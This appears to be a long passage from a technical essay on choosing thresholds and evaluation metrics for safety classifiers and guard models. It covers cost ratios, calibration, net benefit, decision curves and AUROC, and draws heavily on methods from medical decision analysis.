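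The formula 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) works only for calibrated scores. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state as a theorem that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the relative cost of a false alarm.

Overconfident scores are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance of being harmful but scores 0.002. The operator lets it pass, although anything above 1% should be reviewed. Another conversation has a 10% chance of being harmful but scores 0.6, so the system suspends the user, although 10% is below the 16.7% threshold for suspension. Both mistakes can happen even if the operator has chosen *k* perfectly.

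Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. They grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The best model for prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for responses had 11.4. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence of 90% to 100%. A model can also have a high F1 and still be poorly calibrated. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on prompts designed to get around safeguards, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

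Newer guards have the same weakness on unfamiliar input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that every public guard model they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one format outside its training, such as the record of an AI agent's actions. They warn that overconfident errors let harm through automatically, while correct but underconfident decisions fill the review queue. These benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful material than ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how accurate scores are near the review threshold of 0.01. Still, even a ten-point error would be ten times that threshold.

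A guard's scores can also be calibrated on its test set but badly wrong in use. If half the test cases were harmful but only 0.1% of live conversations are, a 1% chance of harm on live traffic corresponds to a score of about 0.91, and the suspension threshold of 16.7% corresponds to 0.995. An operator who flagged every conversation scoring above 0.01 would send far too many to review.

Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling, for example, makes all the scores more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on labelled data. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better for responses, while a method that needs no labelled data worked well for prompts. Developers can also leave the scores unchanged and test different thresholds to find the one with the lowest error cost. Elkan recommended this for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme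 probabilities, and Flores and colleagues note that it amounts to recalibrating the model.

*Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an audit of autism screening models, found thresholds by trial and error at several cost ratios. The table compares them with the thresholds the formula gives.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Threshold from the formula | Cheapest threshold found | Recall | Precision |
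|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 34% | 72.9% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2% | 100% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2% | 100% | 41.0% |

The two agree well up to a ratio of five and then diverge. This makes little practical difference here, because lowering the threshold from 14% to 2% flags only about 1% more people.

If some miscalibration will remain, Rothblum and Yona propose the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, which is the most the operator could lose compared with using the best threshold in hindsight. When one error is much worse than the other, this threshold goes further to avoid the worse one. A doctor who would normally treat patients at a predicted risk of 5% might treat at 4%, because undertreating if the prediction is too low would do far more harm than overtreating if it is too high.

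### Where the exchange rate comes from

Many evaluations set the ratio between the penalties for the two errors without justifying it. *Exposing Critical Safety Failures*, a study of language models that screen chemicals for toxicity, penalises a missed hazard five times as heavily as a false alarm. Even this modest ratio gave poor scores to models with more than 90% accuracy on one data set. But a laboratory that applied the ratio to its decisions would pass any compound with less than a 16.7% chance of being hazardous, which few toxicologists would probably accept.

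A more careful approach is to ask people. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) had groups of postgraduate health students list and discuss the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms, and the share given to false alarms is the threshold. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups set the threshold at just over 50%, so they considered the two errors about equally bad. When two groups also decided on descriptions of individual patients, their choices implied a threshold of 36%, or a *k* of about 1.8. The order of the two results doesn't settle which one better reflects what the students valued.

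An operator could run the same exercise with reviewers, users and people harmed by the content. The point scale would need adapting for severe harms, because anyone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm has to give false alarms slightly less than one point in total.

Severity tiers need fewer judgements. The operator sorts harms into a few levels and gives each level an exchange rate, using cases that people already agree on as reference points. In medicine, *A comparison of C/B ratios from studies using receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* (Cantor, Sun and colleagues, 1999) collected published ratios and ranked them so that other researchers could place a new condition among them. Finding a case was worth 400 false alarms in tuberculosis screening, the highest ratio, and about 0.4 in repairing decayed teeth, the lowest, which means a dentist should be 73% sure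 before drilling. For conditions that were directly life-threatening but curable, the ratio was above 20. However, only two studies had calculated their ratio, and the other 11 relied on an overall educated guess.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount. A bank that refuses a legitimate payment misses out on a 2% fee and annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

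Harmful conversations have no market price, so Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive the cost of an error from other sources, including how much the people who labelled the data disagreed. An error on a comment that all ten labellers called toxic counts about seven times as much as an error on one that split them six to four. Their metric, normalised excess cost, is the cost of a classifier's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. On a large set of online comments, one classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalised excess cost of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about.

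Kang and Mussmann also tried weighting training examples by these costs, which reduced the excess cost by 14.5% for photographs of injured turkeys but raised it by 6.6% for photographs of plants. The metric was almost uncorrelated with F2 on the comment data, so a classifier chosen for its F2 could do badly on the clear-cut cases.

Agreement between labellers measures how clear a case is, not how much harm it does. Ten people may agree that a comment is a mild insult but split evenly on a chemistry question that could help somebody make a weapon. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that low agreement can also reflect bias against a group underrepresented among the labellers. Their framework also accepts costs that aren't based on agreement if an operator has them, and it would need such costs for severe harms.

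### Objections to stating an exchange rate

Some people object to measuring a death and a delayed homework answer on the same scale. In *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, Huang (2026) makes the milder point that consequences such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify precisely. One reply is that every threshold trades missed harms against false alarms, whether or not anyone assigns them explicit weights. That alone may not persuade someone who thinks the trade is wrong in principle.

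In our view, comparing how many false alarms each extra caught harm adds is useful even without a common scale for the two errors. Suppose an operator runs two similar services with the same kinds of harm and the same intervention. In one, catching one more harmful case would add 10 false alarms. In the other, catching the last one added 10,000. Lowering the first threshold and raising the second would catch the same number of harms with 9,990 fewer false alarms. The operator can find this waste by calculating the rate for each service, but the calculation doesn't settle who should bear the false alarms. An operator may also reasonably rule out some interventions, such as automatic reports to the police, however many harms they would catch.

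Catastrophic harms make *k* harder to set. Even if a missed request could contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people, *k* need not be so large that the operator should flag everything, because *B* is the average benefit of acting on a harmful case and very few harmful requests would lead to an attack. Suppose an attack would be as bad as a billion needless reviews, and one harmful conversation in a million would lead to an attack unless it was flagged. The risk of an attack then adds 1,000 to *k*, which is high but usable.

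Nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is right. If the true chance could be anywhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000, its contribution to *k* is between 10 and 100,000, and that alone would put the threshold between 9% and 0.001%. The operator also couldn't check scores near 0.001%, because finding a handful of harmful conversations there would mean labelling hundreds of thousands. In this case the objection seems largely right, and the calculation is mainly useful for showing which assumption matters most.

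The right value of *B* also depends on what the score predicts. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the value of treating it. If a classifier predicts policy violations, *B* should include the chance that a violation leads to real harm. If it predicts the harm itself, *B* should leave that chance out because the score already includes it.

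Even for ordinary harms, people disagree about *k*. Jacobs and colleagues asked two groups when to switch HIV patients to a second-line treatment. One group's answers implied that a wrongly delayed switch was about three times as bad as a needless one, while the other group's implied that it was 1.4 times as bad. Judging that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm narrows the threshold only to somewhere below 50%, so Smits seems too optimistic in suggesting that a qualitative judgement of which error is worse is enough.

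A rough range is much more useful. If the people involved agree that *k* for review is between 50 and 200, the threshold is between 0.5% and 2%. Their remaining disagreement matters only for conversations that score between those two thresholds, and the operator can count those and read a sample of them.

### Fixing one error rate instead

Operators who don't want to state a cost ratio can set a limit on one error and minimise the other. For example, they might require recall of at least 95% or a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the theory of hypothesis testing, which also caps one error rate. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), classification researchers began using it only in the 2000s, but Huang traces the idea in statistics to 1950. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar limit when they set their threshold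 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

A limit is easy to explain and audit, and it suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers or a legal requirement to meet. It still implies an exchange rate between the two errors, which appears in Huang's analysis as a multiplier that converts accuracy on one class into accuracy on the other. When the operator caps false alarms, this multiplier is the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold, so anyone who knows the base rate can convert it into *k*. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses the connection in reverse, finding classifiers that meet the limits by solving a problem with explicit costs.

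With the neighbouring thresholds assumed earlier, a 1% cap on false alarms in the running example implies a *k* between 50 and 200. If harmful conversations became ten times as common and the curve stayed the same, the same cap would imply a *k* between 5 and 20. The operator would raise far fewer false alarms for each harmful conversation caught, but the cap would still prevent it from catching more, even though nobody had decided that harm mattered less.

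Requiring a minimum recall can lead to many more false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and that raising recall from 90% to 95% increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 6%. The classifier catches 50 more harmful conversations but raises 49,950 more false alarms, or 999 for each additional harmful conversation caught. An operator might accept that ratio for help with chemical weapons, but probably not for insults.

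A classifier may also miss the recall target on new data. Huang simulated diagnostic tests that reached 95% recall on their training data, and their recall on new cases was lower on average because the procedure picks the combination of measurements that happens to look best on the training data. Huang's correction repeatedly splits the training data in half to estimate this bias, then adjusts the threshold. An operator can then aim to meet the target on average, or add a safety margin to meet it with high probability. The margin can be large when labelled harms are scarce. For example, if a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful test conversations, its true recall could plausibly be from 89% to 98%.

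## Net benefit and decision curves

The seriousness of each type of error also determines whether a classifier is worth using. Acting on a classifier's flags can do more harm than good even if it has good recall and a low false-alarm rate. Medical statisticians check for this with net benefit, which measures harms caught and false alarms on one scale, and with decision curves, which plot net benefit across a range of thresholds.

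### The problem in medicine

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). At the time, researchers typically used measures of accuracy to judge models that predict disease, and these measures leave out the consequences for patients. A full decision analysis included those consequences, but it often required extra data and was cumbersome for models that give a continuous score. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that needed only the data used to test the model. They first applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, glands next to the prostate.

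Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models that predicted which men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, would turn out to have cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. Doctors couldn't tell from these measures which model to use, or whether to use either. The decision curves showed that neither model was better than offering every one of these men a biopsy, except for patients who would want a risk above 30% before agreeing to one, and few men would require a risk that high.

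### Counting in harms caught

If an operator screens *N* cases and judges one caught harm to be worth *k* false alarms, then

net benefit = TP ÷ *N* − FP ÷ (*N* × *k*)

Each false alarm cancels 1 ÷ *k* of a caught harm. Medical papers usually write this weight as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. The two expressions are equal when the threshold is derived from the costs. The formula is much older than decision curves. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a paper on AI in breast screening, traces it to an 1884 publication by Peirce.

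Per million conversations, the classifier in the running example catches 900 harms and raises 9,990 false alarms. If flags lead to review (*k* = 100), its net benefit is 900 − 9,990 ÷ 100, or about +800. If they lead to automatic suspension (*k* = 5), it is 900 − 9,990 ÷ 5, or −1,098. The unit is harms caught, so +800 is as good as catching 800 harmful conversations with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so, as with the C-score, the classifier is worth using for review but is worse than flagging nothing for automatic suspension. The break-even value of *k* is 11.1, the number of false alarms per harm caught.

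Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, which is 1,000 per million here, so the classifier achieves 80% of the maximum for review. Net benefit always ranks classifiers in the same order as the C-score on the same data, but its zero point is more convenient.

The other default is to flag everything. In the running example, that would catch all 1,000 harmful conversations and raise 999,000 false alarms, for a net benefit of −8,990 at *k* = 100. Flagging everything is often current practice in medicine, as with the biopsies, and a children's forum does the same if its moderators read every post before publishing it. Rothblum and Yona compare a model with the better of the two defaults and call it clinically harmful if it does worse than that default at some threshold.

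*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends counting unnecessary interventions avoided when the default is to flag everything. An evaluator calculates this number by multiplying the difference in net benefit between the classifier and flagging everything by *k*. If moderators had been reading all million conversations, the classifier would spare them 989,010 benign ones and miss 100 harmful ones. Each miss offsets 100 saved reviews, so the net saving is about 979,000 reviews.

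### Drawing and reading the curve

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) set out the steps for drawing a decision curve in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*. The evaluator picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives at or above it, and calculates net benefit using the exchange rate that the threshold implies. The evaluator repeats this at every reasonable threshold for each model and for the two defaults, flagging everything and flagging nothing. The plot has the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Flagging nothing gives a flat line at zero. The line for flagging everything starts at the base rate and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate.

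Moving along the horizontal axis of a decision curve changes the weight of a false alarm. If the classifier gives scores, it also changes which cases are flagged, but a test that only gives a yes or no flags the same cases throughout.

Their worked example has 100 men with raised PSA, of whom 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer accepts nine needless ones, so *k* is 9. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75 ÷ 9, or 16.7, if the doctor biopsies everyone, and 22 − 50 ÷ 9, or 16.4, if the doctor biopsies only men with a high marker, so this doctor should ignore the marker. At a threshold of 20%, where *k* is 4, using the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.3 for biopsying everyone. The two curves cross at a threshold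 of about 11%.

Vickers and colleagues drew the curves only up to a 20% risk of cancer, since they thought no doctor or patient would reasonably require a higher risk before doing a biopsy. They had an imaginary urologist explain the lower limit of 5%, who says that about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that.

The strategy with the highest curve at a given threshold is the best one for anyone with that threshold. This rule is simple, but Vickers and colleagues report in their 2019 guide that they had seen speakers show a decision curve and then admit they didn't understand it. They suggest relabelling the axes "benefit" and "preference".

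### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Suppose the operator in the running example can also use a stricter classifier, B, which catches 60% of harmful conversations and flags 0.1% of benign ones. Per million conversations, B catches 600 harms and raises 999 false alarms, while the original classifier, A, catches 900 and raises 9,990. The table gives each classifier's net benefit in harms caught per million conversations. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero in every row.

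| Exchange rate *k* | Threshold | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (suspension) | 16.7% | −1,098 | +400 | −198,800 |
| 30 | 3.2% | +567 | +567 | −32,300 |
| 100 (review) | 1.0% | +800 | +590 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | +890 | +599 | +1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | +899 | +600 | +900 |

A catches 300 more harms than B and raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra harm caught, so their curves cross at a *k* of about 30. The operator should use A for review and B for suspension.

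Each of the usual metrics ranks the two classifiers the same way for both interventions. F1 is higher for B, at 0.46 against 0.15, while the area under straight lines through each operating point is higher for A, at 0.945 against 0.80. Net benefit ranks the classifiers differently for the two interventions because its formula includes *k*.

A and B could also be a single classifier at two thresholds. The operator could then review the conversations that score above the lower threshold and suspend only the users whose conversations score above the higher one.

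### Why a curve falls below a default

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, restates both comparisons in terms that are easier to check. A classifier beats flagging nothing exactly when its precision is higher than the threshold. It beats flagging everything exactly when the share of harmful cases among those it doesn't flag is lower than the threshold.

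Classifier A's precision of 8.3% is well above the 1% threshold for review and well below the 16.7% threshold for suspension, so its net benefit in the table is positive for review and negative for suspension. About one in 9,900 of the conversations A doesn't flag is harmful, so flagging everything would be better than using A only at thresholds below 0.01%.

The size of the net benefit follows from the same quantities:

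net benefit = flag rate × (precision − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

Hoessly uses these conditions to explain two failures already known from simulations. A model that overestimates risk flags people whose true risk is below the threshold. This lowers the share of true cases in the flagged group and can make the model worse than treating no one, mostly at thresholds above the base rate. A model that underestimates risk fails to flag people it should and can become worse than treating everyone, mostly at thresholds below the base rate. When one conversation in a thousand is harmful, nearly every threshold an operator would consider is above the base rate, so a safety classifier is more likely to do net damage by overestimating risk than by underestimating it.

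A classifier can also pass both tests overall and fail one of them in every subgroup. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%. Overall, exactly 80% of the people the model scores at 0.8 are ill, as are exactly 20% of those it scores at 0.2. But only four of the ten men it flags are ill, so for men it is worse than treating nobody. Six of the ten women it doesn't flag are ill, so for women it is worse than treating everybody. A guard model could fail in the same way for users who write in different languages, and a single decision curve for all traffic would not show it.

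Hoessly also recommends plotting precision against the threshold next to the decision curve. This should be especially useful for rare harms, because at a base rate of 0.1%, the positive part of a decision curve lies between 0 and 0.001, while precision still ranges from 0 to 100%.

### Cost curves

Computer scientists have their own version of this plot, the cost curve, which shows the expected cost of errors instead of the net benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared it with the decision curve. One type, the Brier curve, has the same horizontal axis as a decision curve and also takes the scores at face value when setting the threshold. Its vertical axis is

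loss = 2 × [(1 − *t*) × *b* × (1 − recall) + *t* × (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate]

where *b* is the base rate. Millard and colleagues proved that net benefit equals *b* − loss ÷ (2 × (1 − *t*)), so at any one threshold the two curves always pick the same winner. For suspension, the losses per million are about 1,000 for classifier B, 1,667 for flagging nothing and 3,497 for classifier A, the same order as in the table. Flores and colleagues proved an equivalent result for regret, which measures how far a classifier falls short of a perfect one.

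The choice between the two plots depends partly on which zero point is more natural. Net benefit is zero when a classifier does no better than flagging nothing, and loss is zero when it makes no errors. Millard and colleagues think the loss plot suits automating work that people already do, such as sorting research articles for a review, where the human decisions are assumed to be correct. For most safety classifiers the alternative is to flag nothing, so we think net benefit is easier to interpret.

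Neither decision curves nor Brier curves allow simple comparisons between thresholds. A decision curve values every caught harm at 1, whatever the threshold, while a Brier curve fixes the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm at 2. Millard and colleagues found that each assumption holds only in special cases, because interventions with different thresholds usually differ in both how much good and how much harm they do.

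An operator therefore can't simply add the +800 from reviewing to the +400 from suspending. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) explain the conversion for a model that doctors use both to prescribe statins and to enrol patients in a lifestyle programme. If the programme prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as the drug, its net benefit should count half as much. Adding the converted figures also assumes that the two interventions don't affect each other, or that the benefit of the second is measured as an addition to the first. Suspending somebody whose conversation a reviewer has already dealt with may add little benefit.

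### Benchmarks with an artificial mix

Like the C-score, net benefit has to be calculated at the base rate of live traffic. For a benchmark with a different mix, an evaluator can combine the measured error rates with the real base rate:

net benefit = *b* × recall − (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate ÷ *k*

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with case-control studies, which recruit fixed numbers of ill and healthy people. Rousson and Zumbrunn adapted decision curves to these studies in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011).

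We know of no published decision curve for a guard model or a content-moderation classifier. *TRACE*, for example, reports miss rates, false-alarm rates and F1. But an operator who knows *b* and *k* can calculate net benefit from the two error rates. PolyGuard-8B, the leader on F1, has a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. At a base rate of 0.1% and a *k* of 100, its net benefit is 904 − 909, or −5 per million, so it would be no better than flagging nothing for the review queue in the running example. At a base rate of 1%, its net benefit would be about +8,100 out of a possible 10,000. Error rates on ordinary traffic may be lower than on a benchmark of difficult prompts, so these figures illustrate the calculation rather than evaluate the model.

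*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guard models on medical questions to chatbots. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. If both have a recall of exactly 98% and *k* is 100, each has a net benefit of 0.490 per question on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign questions. At a base rate of 0.1%, net benefit is about 340 per million questions for Llama Guard and 850 for ShieldGemma. At that base rate, net benefit is zero when *k* is about 65 for Llama Guard and 13 for ShieldGemma.

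Even these figures may be too favourable, because the chatbot would have refused some of the harmful questions without the guard. When Llama Guard screened the input to one chatbot, a measure linked to the quality of its refusals fell from 96.2% to 1.3%, because a stock message replaced the chatbot's own, more thoughtful refusal. An operator who wants to know what a guard adds should count only the harms that the chatbot would not have prevented by itself.

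### Noisy estimates for rare harms

When harm is rare, estimates of net benefit depend on a small number of harmful cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that a common rule of thumb for testing a model is at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They consider such rules only a starting point. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 100 harmful conversations by random sampling requires labelling about 100,000 conversations.

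Even that sample would leave a wide margin of error. The estimate for classifier A in the review queue would be +800 per million, with a 95% interval from about +610 to +990. With 10,000 labelled conversations, only about ten would be harmful, too few for the operator to tell whether A or B was better for review.

The operator can compare a classifier with flagging nothing without searching for missed harms, because the formula with the flag rate and precision needs labels only for flagged cases. If the operator labels 1,000 randomly chosen flags from classifier A, about 83 will be harmful, and the margin of error on the net benefit will be about the same as from labeling 100,000 random conversations. To compare A with B, the operator can label a sample of each classifier's flags.

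The comparison with flagging everything is much harder, because it depends on the harms left among the unflagged cases. It is harder still at very low thresholds, where the classifier flags almost everybody and its curve nearly coincides with the curve for flagging everything. Vickers and colleagues calculated in 2023 how large a study would have to be to show a statistically significant advantage for a good prostate cancer model over a biopsy for everyone. Their example had 600 patients. At a threshold of 10%, it would need four or five times as many, and at 7.5% about 12,000. At 5%, even 250,000 patients would probably not be enough.

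They conclude that evaluators shouldn't demand statistical significance. Someone who must take one of two buses to catch a train should choose the one more likely to arrive on time, even if the difference isn't significant. They think uncertainty should influence whether to collect more data, but that evaluators should for now choose the option with the highest expected value.

*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) estimates the probability that a new strategy is better than the current one, and suggests collecting more data before switching if the new strategy has a high probability of being worse. Hoessly also recommends showing the uncertainty around a curve.

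The argument about the buses seems right for an operator choosing between two classifiers for an existing review queue. It is weaker for the decision to start suspending users automatically, because the operator can delay that decision while somebody labels more flags, and wrongly suspended users may not get back what they lost.

Evaluators who test a classifier on its own training data will get a decision curve that is too high. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) found in simulations that repeated tenfold cross-validation was the best correction. In this method, the evaluator divides the data into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and rotates the parts.

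### Miscalibrated scores

A decision curve uses the threshold both to weigh false alarms and to decide which cases the classifier flags, so it penalises scores that are too high or too low. The 2019 guide gives the example of dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and turn down a biopsy.

This is useful if the operator plans to use the scores as they are, but misleading if it would recalibrate them first. Millard and colleagues therefore suggest drawing a second curve above the first to show the highest net benefit the classifier could reach at each exchange rate with the best cut-off on its scores. The gap between the curves is the possible gain from recalibration. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, a fifth of them positive, recalibration would have substantially raised net benefit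 at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The figures for classifiers A and B don't have this problem because they come from counts at fixed operating points.

Some researchers now train models to maximise net benefit directly. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) develop a method that adds up small whole-number points for each risk factor, with the points chosen to maximise net benefit over a set of thresholds. They argue that a model that is well calibrated overall can still lead to bad decisions if its estimates are imprecise near the threshold in use. On eight public datasets and a large set of loan records, their models did about as well as standard methods or better.

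### One exchange rate for every harm

Net benefit counts every caught harm equally. Suppose ten of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example are requests for help with a weapon and the other 990 are insults. Classifier A misses 100 conversations, and its net benefit for review is +800 whether those 100 include all ten weapons requests or none.

One remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for each type of harm, with its own *k*. If one classifier has to serve every category, the operator also needs to know how much is at stake in each. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two groups of patients of equal size. In one, treatment hardly matters either way, and the best threshold is 10%. In the other, the decision is a matter of life and death, but the best threshold is nearly the same, at 11%. Averaging net benefit across the two groups with equal weight would be a poor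 way to choose a model. An operator who gives equal weight to the net benefit for insults and for weapons requests would make the same mistake.

### The cost of running the classifier

The basic formula also leaves out the work of building and maintaining the classifier, the computing power and possible delay involved in each check, and some loss of privacy for users when software scans their messages.

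Vickers and Elkin's method allows an evaluator to subtract a "test harm" from a model's net benefit to account for costs that arise with every case. Vickers and colleagues (2016) give the example of a prostate cancer model that requires an MRI scan. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer, assuming the scan was perfect, the evaluator subtracts 1 ÷ 30, or 0.033, from the net benefit at every threshold.

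An operator could ask how many conversations it would put through a perfect classifier to catch one harm. If the answer is 10,000, the test harm is 100 per million, and classifier A's net benefit for review falls from +800 to +700. If the answer is 1,000, the test harm is 1,000 per million and the classifier isn't worth running. The one-off cost of building a classifier doesn't grow with the number of cases, so the operator has to compare it with the total net benefit over the classifier's lifetime.

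## Evaluating a classifier when the cost ratio is uncertain

Net benefit gives a clear answer once somebody has chosen *k*, but developers often have to compare classifiers before that. For example, a developer might sell one guard model to many companies, some of which will use it to pick conversations for review and others to block messages. The developer knows only that the companies' exchange rates lie between 20 and 500, which puts their thresholds between about 4.8% and 0.2%.

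The decision curves of classifiers A and B cross at a *k* of 30, so neither is better for every customer. A developer who can ship only one has to average performance over the customers' cost ratios. Many familiar metrics already average over cost ratios, but they may include ratios that no customer has.

### Matching the metric to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort metrics by two questions about how people will use the classifier. The first is whether each case can be decided separately or only a fixed number can be flagged, as when reviewers can read only 500 conversations a day. The second is whether the developer knows the threshold when choosing the model. If the developer doesn't, the threshold counts as unknown, even though each customer will later settle on an exact one.

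| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Threshold known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or recall among the top *K* cases |

The developer's problem belongs in the top left, which Flores and colleagues consider the most common situation in practice. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check which metrics researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with a two-class classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, while 78.8% at CHIL reported AUROC. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score, and log loss was also rare.

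A stronger model reread the papers that had such classifiers and confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a handful by hand. This is fairly good evidence that accuracy and AUROC dominate, but the evidence that they don't fit the decisions is weaker. The stronger model's results suggested that nearly all the decisions were separate, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. Many of the papers may also have been comparing training methods, with no particular use in mind.

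### What each metric averages over

Flores and colleagues compare the metrics by regret, which is half the loss plotted on a Brier curve. With *t* as the threshold and *b* as the base rate,

regret = *t* × (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate + (1 − *t*) × *b* × (1 − recall)

A false alarm costs *t* and a missed harm costs 1 − *t*, so a missed harm is *k* times as bad. The metrics in the table differ in how much weight they give each value of *t*.

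Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, where *k* is 1. A developer who relied on accuracy would ship neither A nor B, because flagging nothing scores higher than either.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a case's score and its label, which is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is benign. A conversation that scores 0.2 has a squared difference of 0.64 if it is harmful and 0.04 if it is benign. A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% evenly. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which suit users for whom a false alarm is worse than a missed harm, and less than 5% falls on the developer's range.

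Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It weights values of *k* evenly on a logarithmic scale, so exchange rates from 10 to 100 count as much as those from 100 to 1,000. This gives more weight to extreme exchange rates than the Brier score does, which suits a developer who is unsure of the order of magnitude of *k*. However, the weighting includes arbitrarily high values of *k*. A single harmful conversation with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite, because the classifier would miss it however high *k* is.

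*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) showed that if users set their thresholds optimally, AUROC averages their losses across cost ratios with weights that depend on the distribution of the classifier's scores. Two classifiers with different score distributions therefore get different weights, even though the costs of errors don't depend on which classifier someone uses. Hand likens this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

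For rare harms, AUROC's weights can be far from what users need. Classifier A leaves 989,110 conversations unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. If its scores are calibrated, the scores of these conversations add up to 100, so at most about 50,000 of them can score above 0.2%. Even if all 10,890 flagged conversations also score above 0.2%, that is only about 6% of all conversations. So about 94% or more of AUROC's weight falls on exchange rates above 500, outside the developer's range.

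This would matter less if one classifier's ROC curve usually lay above the others everywhere. But Hand cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers in which that happened on only one of ten datasets.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUROC by pointing out that it is consistent as a measure of ranking. They also found a cost interpretation that uses the same rule for every classifier. In this interpretation, the cost ratio is drawn at random, and the threshold is the score of a separately chosen random case.

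Flach and colleagues consider it too optimistic to assume optimal thresholds, since users may not know how to find them and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. That is a fair point, but assuming that users ignore costs when they choose a threshold seems much too pessimistic. Under one version of their assumptions, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because users often set the threshold in the wrong place.

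*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits Hand's criticism to settings where the decision on each case depends only on that case's score and the threshold. If reviewers take the highest-scoring cases until they run out of time, each decision also depends on the other cases' scores, which is consistent with AUROC's place in the right-hand column of the table.

Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. But the default weights are concentrated around equal costs and put only about 0.7% of the total on the developer's range. Hand recommends that researchers who have a view about the costs use their own weights and also report the H measure with the default weights.

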